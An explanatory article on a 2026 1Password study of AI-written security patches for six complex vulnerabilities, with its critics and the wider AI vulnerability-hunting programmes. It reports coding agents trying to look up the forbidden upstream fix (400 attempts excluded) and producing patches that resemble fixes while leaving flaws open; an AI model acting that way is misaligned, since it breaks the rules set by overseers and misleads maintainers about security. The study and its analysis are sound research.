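# Do AI-generated security patches work? The 1Password study and the evidence around it

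## What a security patch must do, and why AI now writes them

A security patch is a change to a program's code that should remove a flaw an attacker could use. In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password manager company 1Password, published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, an experiment on how well AI models write such patches. They reported that slightly more than half of the 6,080 patches they counted left the flaw open, created a new one, or did both. The patches were for six vulnerabilities that the researchers chose for being complicated to fix, so this is not a failure rate for security patches in general.

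### Blocking an attack and removing a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually get an entry in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and people refer to them by their CVE numbers. One of the six vulnerabilities in the study, CVE-2026-31431, nicknamed "Copy Fail", is a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers.

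To exploit a flaw in code, an attacker has to get input to it. An exploit path is a route through the code that lets this input reach the flaw, and a vulnerability may have several. A proof of concept is a sample input or small program that follows one such path to show that someone can trigger the flaw. People who report vulnerabilities often attach one. Rerunning it after a patch is a convenient way for developers to check whether the attack still works, but this tests only the path that the proof of concept follows.

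An invented example shows how much that can miss. Suppose a website has a page where visitors check whether a server is online. The visitor types the server's name, and the program pastes it after the word `ping` and passes the whole line to the shell, the component that executes typed commands. In the shell, a semicolon ends one command and starts another. A visitor who types the proof of concept, `example.com; cat passwords.txt`, therefore gets the answer about the server and then the contents of the password file.

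The quickest patch deletes every semicolon from what visitors type. The proof of concept now fails, the page still works for honest visitors, and a developer who checks only those two things will consider the job done. But the shell also starts a second command after a vertical bar, after an ampersand or on a new line, and an attacker needs only one of these. The root cause, meaning the underlying mistake that makes the attack possible at all, is that the program hands visitors' text to something that executes text. A better patch drops the shell and starts the ping program directly, with the visitor's text as the server's name and nothing else. A semicolon is then just an odd character in the name of a server that does not exist. (Even here a careful developer would refuse names that begin with a hyphen, because ping treats those as settings.)

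The semicolon filter is a fragile fix because it blocks the known attack but leaves the dangerous code in place, where another input might reach it. If a nightly job also reads server names from a list that users upload, and builds the same command line in a different file, patching only the web page leaves that exploit path open. If the developer instead accepts only letters and dots everywhere, that stops the attack but also rejects valid names such as `server-2.example.com`. This would be a behaviour-changing fix, which closes the vulnerability but wrongly alters what the program otherwise does. Programmers use the word regression for anything that a change breaks or makes unsafe.

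Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as a success, or a "clean fix", only if it closed every known exploit path and made no erroneous change to the application's behaviour. As a reference answer they used the upstream fix, the patch that the software's own maintainers had released. Requiring a clean fix is much stricter than requiring a patch to defeat a proof of concept, and some of the later argument about the study depends on which of these standards a reader takes "works" to mean.

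One of the six real vulnerabilities led to patches much like this filter. It was in Spring AI, a library for adding AI features to Java programs, where users' input could reach a component that evaluates text as code. According to 1Password's own summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), both models often neutralised selected characters in the input. A correct fix would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted one.

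Coding agents wrote all of these patches. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search a project's files, edit them, run commands, look at the errors and try again. The study used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, both with the looser restrictions that the companies grant to vetted security professionals. Neither model is the newest any more.

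### Why patching became the bottleneck in 2026

Finding a serious vulnerability used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, which limited how many flaws anyone had to fix. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within weeks. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it.

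Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme of the same name that gives defenders this model before attackers have anything similar. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners use the model to search their own code and the open-source code they depend on. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 partners to the existing group of roughly 50, as described in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

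AI is now used to write patches because it finds vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can fix them. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of these serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to disclose more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes.

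Seventy-five out of 530 is about one in seven, and not everyone accepted Anthropic's explanation. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found "something fishy about the data" and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count: the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely started, some projects patch without announcing it, and the people who write the patches were already overloaded. Only the last is a reason to want AI to write patches, and the May figures don't show how much of the low count it explains.

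An August interview about the first half of 2026 gives another reason for caution about how urgent all this was. Josh Bressers, who hosts the podcast *Open Source Security*, spoke with Patrick Garrity of the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck. According to Bressers's (2026) summary, the number of CVE entries had risen sharply, but the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited was not growing year over year. The two also wondered where the Glasswing findings were, since these should have been appearing in public data by then. The pressure that is easy to document is therefore on maintainers, who have more reports to deal with.

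OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. It combines tools, partnerships and access arrangements. Its main tool, Codex Security, scans a codebase for vulnerabilities, checks whether an attacker could reach them, drafts a patch and tries to verify it. People decide which changes to apply. OpenAI offers a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to defenders it has verified. The company expanded the programme on 22 June and made repair its focus, writing in *Daybreak* (2026) that "the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities".

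OpenAI reported in the same announcement that Codex Security had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and OpenAI had automatically determined that over 500,000 were fixed. OpenAI did not explain there how it makes the automatic determination. The method matters because a check that only repeats the original attack would accept the semicolon filter in the website example as a fix.

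Patch the Planet, which OpenAI announced the same day, is the part of Daybreak for open-source projects, many of which have very few developers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 percent of the code added in a year. A flood of machine-generated reports, many of them false alarms, makes more work for such a small team even when some of the reports are right. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the initiative aims to filter out poor reports before they reach maintainers and to provide fixes along with the findings.

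OpenAI founded it with Trail of Bits, a security consulting firm, and brought in HackerOne and Calif to help sort reports, handle disclosure and search for more vulnerabilities. Each engagement starts with a conversation about what the project's maintainers want. Trail of Bits' engineers then use OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities, reproduce each finding by hand, throw out duplicates, reassess the severity, and develop and test patches. The maintainers decide which patches to merge. The first participants included cURL, Go and Python. According to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, a selected project gets an engineer's full attention for a week. OpenAI says its models still produce a high volume of false positives, which is why they don't patch software unattended.

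After the first week, which covered 19 projects, Trail of Bits wrote in *Introducing Patch the Planet* that finding bugs had become the easy part and that the effort now went into everything afterwards, including getting the severity right and "writing a patch a maintainer will accept". OpenAI has since put more money behind the programme. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, for which open-source maintainers can register their interest, according to The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026).

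### The study and the podcast

Work on the 1Password study began on 20 May 2026, two days before Anthropic's progress report, and the paper came out on 6 August. On 15 September, Trail of Bits (2026) argued that the headline rate is a misleading guide to ordinary patching work. Keith Hoodlet, one of the three researchers, discussed the study on *Open Source Security* on 12 October. 1Password issued a revision on 26 October and notes that Hoodlet is an author of the August paper but not of the updates.

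In its critique, Trail of Bits was answering criticism of its own work, because the August paper includes a case study of patches from Patch the Planet. That is a reason to check the firm's arguments against the data, which 1Password published in full, rather than dismiss them.

The title of the podcast episode, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), is blunter than the paper's and doesn't mention that the study was limited to six complex vulnerabilities. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, points out that the researchers stated this restriction clearly but news summaries often left it out. He adds that many vulnerabilities are relatively easy to fix by changing one line or a few adjacent lines, and that AI can be especially good at these fixes once someone has told it what needs fixing.

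Hoodlet, who heads 1Password's research team, Off-by-1 Labs, told Bressers that Mythos had prompted the work. He expected defenders to face many more disclosed vulnerabilities, in both open and closed software, and to use AI to deal with them, so he wanted to know how good the models were at fixing real ones. A team member later remarked that the patches were "sort of like" artifacts in the shape of a fix, which look like fixes but are not. Hoodlet turned this into the acronym FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

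Most of what he said about the design concerned memorisation. Academic studies often test models on vulnerabilities that are six, twelve or eighteen months old. By then the upstream fix is likely to be in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce it from memory, inflating the measured success rate. Bressers had run into this problem himself when he gave a small Qwen model deliberately confusing code from a programming contest to see whether it could work out what the code did. The model recognised the contest entry instead.

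The researchers therefore wanted recent vulnerabilities. The oldest of the six became public on 26 March, 55 days before the researchers started. They also wanted serious vulnerabilities that a team would hurry to fix, and the six average 9.1 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale. Finally, they wanted the upstream fix to be complicated, which Hoodlet explained on the podcast as changing more than one file of code, not counting tests. He called that condition "surprisingly very important".

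## How the experiment was run

### Choosing the vulnerabilities

The August paper's complexity condition is a little looser than the one Hoodlet gave on the podcast. Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that the upstream fix had to "touch multiple files, functions, or code paths" and make non-trivial changes, so a fix that rewrote two functions in a single file would have qualified too.

They set four other conditions. The software had to be open source, because the coding agents needed the full code and its documentation. The vulnerability had to be serious and affect widely used software, letting an attacker read private data, tamper with the software or its data, or knock the software out of service. The maintainers had to have already released a fix, which served as the reference answer. The vulnerability also had to have been disclosed recently, so that the agents were unlikely to have memorised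 the fix.

Each vulnerability had to be recently disclosed and have a published fix. A model probably can't remember a fix that is a few weeks old, but an agent with the right tools can find it online. Bressers raised this problem on the podcast. The researchers forbade the agents to access the upstream fixes and then checked each attempt for signs that an agent had tried to.

These are the six vulnerabilities they chose, with their CVSS severity scores:

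| Software | Identifier | Disclosed in 2026 | Type | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI | CVE-2026-22738 | 26 March | Remote code execution without logging in | 9.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ | CVE-2026-34197 | 7 April | Remote code execution after logging in | 8.8 |
| Gemini CLI | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g | 23 April | Code execution through prompt injection, bypassing a trust check | 10.0 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | CVE-2026-31431 | 29 April | Local privilege escalation | 7.8 |
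| Google Chrome | CVE-2026-8512 | 12 May | Sandbox escape that needs some action by the user | 8.3 |
| Exim | CVE-2026-45185 | 12 May | Remote code execution without logging in | 9.8 |

Remote code execution lets an attacker elsewhere on the network run code of their choice on the machine. ActiveMQ passes messages between programs, and Exim is a mail server. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that such an agent reads. The Gemini CLI vulnerability's identifier comes from GitHub's advisory database, not the CVE catalogue, although the researchers call all six vulnerabilities CVEs. Chrome's sandbox is the restricted environment where the browser runs web pages to keep a malicious one from reaching the rest of the computer.

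The types in the table describe what an attacker gains, but the programming mistakes behind them are quite different. According to 1Password, the mistake in Chrome was a "use-after-free" in the feature that gives websites access to files on macOS. The browser kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, when something else might already have been stored there. Spring AI's mistake, passing users' input to an evaluator, did not involve memory.

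Copy Fail has the lowest score of the six, yet a post on Schneier on Security called it "the worst Linux vulnerability in years". The kernel keeps copies of files in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. An ordinary user can combine the kernel's cryptography interface with a function for moving data around to overwrite the memory copy of someone else's file, four bytes at a time. The file on disk never changes, so security tools that compare files with their known checksums don't detect the tampering. The exploit works unmodified on most major versions of Linux. Copy Fail scores lower than a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach because an attacker must first be able to run code on the machine.

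### Models and settings

Mierczuk and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models account for most of professional developers' use of language models. Claude Code ran Opus 4.8 and Codex ran GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT 5.5 in the paper). The team had access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which are for vetted security users. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests that look like hacking, which can also hinder defenders.

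The researchers otherwise left the settings at their defaults. The effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does on a task, defaulted to medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. Trail of Bits objected that neither model ran at its highest setting and that the researchers didn't measure what more effort would have changed. 1Password explained in its October revision that default settings and cost limits were among the "plausible developer constraints" the study was meant to model. The experiment therefore tested the two tools roughly as a developer would find them after installation, with the security access added, rather than at their best.

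The two models ran at unequal effort settings, but Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they did not intend a head-to-head comparison. They used two models mainly so that each could review the other's patches and offset its biases. In a head-to-head comparison, the unequal settings would be a serious fault, since any difference in results could come from them.

### Modes and prompts

Each attempt combined a mode with a prompt. The mode is the set of conditions under which the model writes its patch, including how it decides that the patch is finished. There were three:

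- In one-shot patching, the model has to get the patch right in a single attempt.
- In iteration with a validator, something checks the patch, and the model can revise it in response.
- In free exploration, the model chooses its own way of working.

Trail of Bits reviewed the study's published code and found that one mode prevented agents from building or running any code. That mode is almost certainly one-shot patching, because the other two modes depend on trying things out. An agent in that mode could read the program and reason about it, but it couldn't check whether its patch compiled.

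The researchers wrote nine templates for the prompt, which is the information and instructions the model starts with, and adapted each template to every vulnerability. The prompts differ in the imagined developer's writing style, the instructions, whether they include output from tools, and how complete and correct the information is.

Correctness is the most contentious of these. On the hypothetical website from the previous section, a visitor can add a second command to the line that runs `ping`. A correct prompt might state that visitors' text reaches the shell and that the program should stop using the shell. An incorrect one might state that the only problem is a missing check for semicolons and instruct the agent to add it. An agent that follows the incorrect prompt produces a bad patch, so it has to disregard part of the prompt to produce a good one.

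According to Trail of Bits, two of the nine prompts direct the agent to a wrong fix. This was deliberate. SC Media's *Prompting for Patches That Fix Vulns Without Adding New Ones*, a summary of an early interview with Hoodlet, lists the "quality and correctness of prompts" among the factors the research considers. A developer in a hurry can easily misdiagnose a flaw, so it is reasonable to test what happens then. Critics object mainly to averaging these attempts with the others.

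The researchers also told agents to leave the project's existing tests alone and, when given a proof of concept, to stop once their patch defeated it. Trail of Bits drew attention to the first instruction because a correct fix sometimes changes what a test should expect, and to the second because the graders also examined exploit paths that the proof of concept didn't touch. On the invented website, an agent that deletes semicolons, reruns `example.com; cat passwords.txt` and sees it fail is supposed to stop, but the grader can still fail the patch because a vertical bar works in place of the semicolon.

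### Counting the attempts

Three modes and nine prompts make 27 combinations. The researchers ran each combination 20 times with each model on each vulnerability:

3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 samples = 540 attempts per model and vulnerability

540 × 2 models × 6 vulnerabilities = 6,480 attempts

They then excluded 400 attempts, about 6 percent, in which the agent appeared to have looked for the real fix. The headline figures are based on the remaining 6,080 patches.

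A language model can write a different patch each time it gets the same request, so the experiment repeated each request twenty times. Twenty samples show how consistently a model succeeds under one set of conditions, and a single lucky or unlucky patch has little influence on the result. But the experiment still covers only six vulnerabilities, which limits what it can show about how well AI handles complicated fixes in general.

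Trail of Bits reported that prompts with a wrong fix made up 22 percent of the data, which matches two prompts out of nine. It reported 36 percent for the mode in which agents couldn't run code, although one mode out of three should be 33 percent. The exclusions can explain the difference if nearly all of the 400 excluded attempts came from the other two modes, because each mode had 2,160 attempts, and 2,160 is 35.5 percent of the remaining 6,080. Fewer attempts may have been excluded from the mode without code execution because agents there had fewer ways to look for the answer.

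### One patch from start to finish

The researchers built their testing software, also called FLAWED, with help from Claude Code. It runs as many attempts to patch a given vulnerability as the user wants, then has AI models assess the results. Opus 4.8, for example, made 540 attempts on Spring AI.

Each attempt starts from a bug specification that a person has prepared. According to Mierczuk and colleagues, this file describes the vulnerability and its upstream fix, and contains instructions and tools for the agent. It can include a reproducer script, a small program that tests whether the vulnerability is still present. The agent can run this script on its own patch if its mode allows. The researchers use the same specification for a whole set of attempts so that every agent faces the same task.

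FLAWED then opens a container, an isolated environment where the agent can work without affecting the other attempts, many of which run in parallel. In this container, Opus 4.8 receives one of the nine prompts, works under one of the three modes, and produces a patch and a transcript of what it did.

Opus 4.8 then gives its own patch a first grade. The grader has a separate prompt and no record of the conversation in which the patch was written, so it can't be swayed by the reasoning that led to the patch. But because it is the same model, it may overlook the same problems it missed when writing the patch.

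GPT-5.5 then grades the same patch. The order would be reversed for a patch by GPT-5.5, so both models grade every patch. The researchers told both graders to treat the upstream fix as correct, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that relies on details from the paper. Both graders therefore use the same standard, but it is only as good as the maintainers' fix.

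The software separately checks the transcript for cheating, which means trying to look up the upstream fix instead of working one out. Attempts that fail this check don't count towards the outcome figures, because copied fixes would tend to raise the share of clean ones. The researchers report these attempts separately as a cheat rate. noze's *Model-generated patches*, an article on an IT company's site, is slightly wrong in saying that the model itself flagged the 400 attempts.

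Last, the researchers combined the two models' grades with equal weight, in effect averaging the share of patches each model put in each category. If Opus 4.8 called 30 out of 100 patches clean and GPT-5.5 called 20 of the same patches clean, the reported figure would be 25 percent. The researchers used an average because the two models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. Averaging prevents one model's grading tendencies from determining the result alone, but it can't show which model was right about a particular patch or remove a mistake that both make. The researchers also selected disagreements between the models for people to review.

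It isn't entirely clear which parts of this process are ordinary software and which are AI. According to the caption of the paper's diagram, an asterisk marks each step that agents mainly carry out, but Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, noticed that the diagram has no asterisks. Models certainly write and grade the patches, and presumably also read the transcripts for signs of cheating.

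Hussain also objected to the phrase "peer review" in the paper, which refers to comments from three people in the industry, not to academic journal review. 1Password released the testing software and all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones, which gives outsiders a better way to check the work than that review. Trail of Bits based its own analysis on this material.

### The five outcomes

A grader places each patch in one of five categories. The examples in the right-hand column again use the invented website, which builds its `ping` command both on a web page and in a nightly job.

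| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S1, clean fix | Closes the vulnerability and leaves the program's other behaviour as it was | Starts `ping` without the shell in both places, and refuses names that begin with a hyphen |
| S2, behaviour-changing fix | Closes the vulnerability but wrongly changes other behaviour | Accepts only letters and dots, and so rejects `server-2.example.com` |
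| S3 | Leaves the vulnerability open | Deletes semicolons, although a vertical bar still works |
| S4 | Closes the old vulnerability but adds a new one | Makes the S1 repair, but also prints visitors' text on the page in a way that lets an attacker insert a script |
| S5 | Leaves the old vulnerability open and adds a new one | Deletes semicolons and makes the same printing mistake |

The study sorts patches by whether the old vulnerability is gone and whether there is a new one, which gives four combinations. It then divides the best combination, old vulnerability gone and no new one, by whether the program still behaves properly. Patches in S3, S4 and S5 count as failures in the headline, even though an S4 patch closes the vulnerability that the agent had to fix. The S3 category doesn't show whether a patch also breaks an ordinary feature.

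Whether a patch is S1 or S2 depends on which changes in behaviour count as wrong. Every security fix changes some behaviour, if only by stopping the attack. 1Password's original August blog post was careless about this. In the wording that noze copied from it, an S1 patch "does not alter application behavior" and an S2 patch "alters application behavior". Taken literally, that would leave almost no patches in S1. In October 1Password changed the description of S2 to a fix that makes "erroneous changes". The August paper had already used "erroneous" in its definition of success, so the revision brought the blog post into line with the paper's existing standard.

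A grader still has to decide what is erroneous. 1Password's examples include patches that reject valid input along with malicious input and patches that subtly change how the program interprets expressions. Another is replacing an allowlist, which permits only what it lists, with a denylist, which permits everything except what it lists. Someone who knows the project might accept one of these changes, at least for a while, to close a serious vulnerability, but the patch would still be S2.

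The grading categories don't account for fragility, which the researchers recorded separately. A fragile fix can be graded S1 or S2 if the grader finds no remaining way to reach the dangerous code, so a careful maintainer might not want to keep even a fix that the study counts as clean.

### What the researchers expected

The two accounts of the researchers' hypothesis differ. In the August paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that when they began on 20 May, research from the previous year had led them to expect AI to fail to fix a new vulnerability, or to create additional ones, more than 30 percent of the time. In the October revision, 1Password said the hypothesis was that AI would produce a clean fix more than 67 percent of the time.

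The August hypothesis sets a minimum for failures, while the October hypothesis sets a minimum for successes. A failure rate above 30 percent means that the success rate is below 70 percent, but not that it is above 67 percent. The August hypothesis counts only S3, S4 and S5 as failures, so a behaviour-changing fix (S2) isn't a failure, but it isn't a success under the October hypothesis either, because only S1 counts. Both hypotheses can be true only if S3, S4 and S5 together make up between 30 and 33 percent of the patches.

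The data therefore support the August version and contradict the October one. Slightly more than half of the patches fell into S3, S4 or S5, well above the 30 percent in the August paper. Only about a quarter were in S1, far below the 67 percent in the October revision. The August wording is the better evidence of what the researchers had in mind, because it is closer in time to the start of the work and all three of them signed it, while Hoodlet is not an author of the revision. It also fits their remark that the data "exceeded our expectations in concerning ways", which makes sense if they had predicted a high failure rate and found a higher one.

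## What share of the patches worked

About a quarter of the patches were clean fixes. TechRadar's *Shock horror*, a news report from the day after publication, gives the share for each of the five outcomes:

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| S1, clean fix | 26.0% | 1,580 |
| S2, behaviour-changing fix | 20.1% | 1,220 |
| S3, vulnerability left open | 49.3% | 3,000 |
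| S4, vulnerability closed but a new one added | 2.3% | 140 |
| S5, vulnerability left open and a new one added | 2.2% | 130 |

The numbers of patches are approximate because each percentage averages the verdicts of two graders, who often disagreed. The percentages add up to 99.9 because of rounding.

Nearly all the failed patches left at least one exploit path open but added no new vulnerability. The graders found new vulnerabilities in only 4.5 percent of patches (S4 and S5 together), but the true share is higher because they overlooked some.

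### Several headlines from one table

People who wrote about the study added these outcomes up in different ways:

| What the patch did | Outcomes added | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left the original vulnerability open | S3 + S5 | 51.5% |
| Left it open, added a new one, or both | S3 + S4 + S5 | 53.9% |
| Anything other than a clean fix | S2 + S3 + S4 + S5 | 74.0% |
| Closed the original vulnerability and added no new one | S1 + S2 | 46.1% |

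(Adding the rounded shares gives 53.8 and 73.9 percent for the second and third rows. Subtracting the successful outcomes from 100 gives the figures in the table, and 53.9 is the one that 1Password published.)

The podcast title, "Half of the AI patches don't work", could loosely describe 49.3, 51.5 or 53.9 percent. Tarre (2026), in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*, quotes Hoodlet as saying that models produce FLAWED patches "53.9% of the time when complex patches are required". That figure counts a patch as working if it closes the vulnerability, even if it makes the program reject valid input.

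The paper counts a patch as successful only if it is a clean fix. By that standard, about three-quarters of the patches failed. 山下 (2026) put this figure in the headline of a report for the Japanese site ITmedia, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, which describes three out of four patches as defective. Mierczuk and colleagues also compared clean fixes with failures when they warned that highly automated patching is more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known ones.

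CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gave an overall success rate of 47 percent, which doesn't match any sum of the outcomes. The closest is S1 plus S2, at 46.1 percent. Adding S4, where the patch closes the original vulnerability but opens another, gives 48.4 percent. CyberScoop probably meant S1 plus S2, since its headline fits the remaining 53.9 percent. But it described the 47 percent as patches that fixed the vulnerability "without introducing new problems", and a reader would reasonably take that to exclude patches that break an ordinary feature, which would make the right figure 26 percent.

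1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the research team's page, is similarly ambiguous. It lists 20 percent as the share of patches that change the application's logic "when they successfully fix a vulnerability". That figure is a share of all patches, though the wording suggests a share of successful fixes. Among the patches that closed the vulnerability without adding another, 44 percent (20.1 out of 46.1) changed the application's logic.

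According to the same page, 17 percent of patches fix the vulnerability robustly, meaning that they are clean and not fragile. In *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026), Hoodlet instead gives 17 percent as a share of the clean fixes. That can't be right, because 83 percent of the clean fixes, or 21.6 percent of all patches, would then be fragile, but the fragile patches in S1 and S2 together make up only about 17 percent of all patches. The website's version is correct, so roughly two-thirds of the clean fixes were robust.

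Every version of the success rate is below the 67 percent that 1Password gives as its hypothesis in the October revision. The hypothesis predates that revision, since Tarre reported it the day after the paper came out.

### Some vulnerabilities were much harder than others

Trail of Bits found that the clean-fix rate ranged from 3 percent for the hardest of the six vulnerabilities to 60 percent for the easiest, but did not name either. 1Password mentions "high variation by vulnerability and codebase" in its revised post but gives no separate rates there.

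Even without the names, the two extremes show how much the average depends on the selection. If each vulnerability counts equally, the four in the middle must average about 23 percent:

(6 × 26 − 3 − 60) ÷ 4 ≈ 23

The overall average would have been about 19 percent without the easiest vulnerability and about 31 percent without the hardest. Replacing one of the six vulnerabilities could therefore have changed that average considerably, even with the same models and prompts.

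Trail of Bits also calculated that the average has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which the researchers had not reported. The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with six other vulnerabilities drawn at random from the same pool. With only six values, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.6 standard errors in each direction:

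26 ± 2.6 × 9 ≈ 3 to 49 percent

This interval is only a rough guide, because the researchers picked the six vulnerabilities deliberately instead of drawing them at random. But it shows why 6,080 patches are less informative than one might expect, since a thousand more patches for Exim would provide almost no information about a seventh vulnerability.

### Right advice, wrong advice and no advice

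The results also depended on the prompts, mainly on whether the advice in them was correct. According to 1Password's revised post, agents produced clean fixes 31 percent of the time when they received only vetted, correct information and guidance, and 15 percent of the time when the information about the root cause or the direction of the fix was wrong.

The first figure is the more discouraging for anyone who wants to use these tools on complicated vulnerabilities. Even a developer who had diagnosed the flaw correctly and told the agent how to fix it would have received a clean fix less than a third of the time.

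Reports from August give much higher figures. According to Underhill, models had a "fix-success rate" of 65.0 percent with accurate guidance, 50.4 percent with none and 15.2 percent with incorrect guidance. flyingpenguin quotes the 65.0 and 15.2 percent figures as a "fix rate", and TechRadar calls them a "success rate". None of the three defines its term.

Whatever it means, it isn't the clean-fix rate. 山下, who was summarising the revised edition of the paper, reports that 24.7 percent of patches were clean when the prompt gave no guidance, about half of Underhill's 50.4 percent. The rate fell to 7.4 percent when the prompt suggested a plausible but wrong fix. The two sets of figures compare as follows:

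| Guidance in the prompt | "Fix-success rate" reported in August | Clean-fix rate reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 15% or 7.4% |

The August measure probably counts every patch that closed the original vulnerability, including those that changed other behaviour. It may also include the few that added a new vulnerability. If so, the 65 percent and 31 percent figures are compatible, because about two-thirds of the patches written with correct guidance closed the vulnerability, but more than half of those had another fault.

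With correct guidance and with none, the clean-fix rate is a little under half of the August fix-success rate. In the last row, the 7.4 percent fits this pattern but the 15 percent doesn't, because it would mean that nearly every patch that closed the vulnerability despite wrong advice was also clean. 1Password may have averaged over a wider range of prompts, since its description includes wrong information about the root cause as well as wrong fixes. It may also have reported the August fix-success rate in place of the clean-fix rate. Neither account gives enough detail to decide between these explanations, so the 15 percent is less certain than the 31 percent.

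All the figures agree that wrong guidance is worse than none. Underhill reports that 1Password advises developers to leave out guidance they are unsure of, and the August rates allow an estimate of how sure they need to be. If *p* is the probability that the guidance is correct, including it pays off on average only when

65.0*p* + 15.2(1 − *p*) > 50.4

which requires *p* to be above about 0.71. The clean-fix rates of 31, 24.7 and 7.4 percent give a similar threshold of 0.73. A developer who is only fairly confident about the cause of a flaw would therefore do better to describe the symptoms and let the agent investigate, at least if other vulnerabilities behave like these six.

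Agents often followed wrong instructions even after finding evidence against them. Underhill and 山下 both report cases in which an agent's own tools returned information that contradicted the prompt, but the agent made the prompt's fix anyway. 山下 adds that models may be more likely to go along with instructions when they run without a person involved.

TechRadar said people are better than AI at catching misleading guidance, but the study didn't test that. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers only remark that, in their experience, developers have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance. Flyingpenguin criticizes almost everything else about the study but accepts that wrong guidance does great harm, because a fifty-point drop is too large for grading errors to explain.

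Only two of the nine prompts were misleading, so they lowered the overall average by just three to five points. If they produced clean fixes 15 percent of the time, the other seven must have averaged about 29 percent, and if they did so 7.4 percent of the time, the others must have averaged about 31 percent.

Underhill reports that the most detailed prompts raised the fix-success rate from 51.8 to 76.3 percent but did little to stop models from adding new vulnerabilities. These August figures use a more lenient measure, so a good part of the patches counted in the 76.3 percent presumably changed the program's behaviour.

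Neither 1Password's post nor Trail of Bits' critique gives a clean-fix rate for each of the three modes, even though developers can easily control whether an agent can build and run the code. Trail of Bits found that when agents could run code and weren't instructed to apply a wrong fix, 86 percent of their patches blocked the supplied exploit, which is a much lower standard than a clean fix. Trail of Bits gave no matching figure for agents that couldn't run code, so the 86 percent doesn't show how much running the code helped.

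### How the press reported the figures

Wheeler's complaint that news summaries often left out the restriction to complex vulnerabilities is truer of headlines than of articles. None of these five headlines includes it, but four of the articles do:

| Report | Main figure or claim | "Complex" in the headline | "Complex" in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberScoop | More than half are broken | No | Yes |
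| TechRadar | 26% fully resolved the issue | No | No |
| Underhill | More than half failed | No | Yes |
| Tarre | 53.9% failed or added a flaw | No | Yes |
| 山下 | Three in four are defective | No | Yes |

A newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation, also included the restriction to "recently disclosed, complex vulnerabilities" when it reported that more than half of the patches failed. TechRadar mentioned that the vulnerabilities were recent but not that the researchers had chosen them because they were complicated to fix, so its readers could not tell that the 26 percent figure might not apply to ordinary flaws.

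TechRadar also opened by claiming that security professionals who use AI to fix vulnerabilities are "most of the time just robbing Peter to pay Paul". The percentages later in the article contradict this. A patch that solves one problem by causing another belongs in S2 or S4, which together make up 22.4 percent of the total. Patches that failed usually didn't solve the original problem.

The article also quoted the researchers' judgement that the expected value of an AI-written patch without human review is "a net-negative by a considerable margin". The outcome percentages can't establish that without an estimate of how much harm each outcome does. Patches in the largest category, S3, leave the vulnerability in place and do most of their damage if people believe they work and stop looking for a proper fix. The researchers' judgement is defensible if that is likely, but the experiment didn't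 test whether it is.

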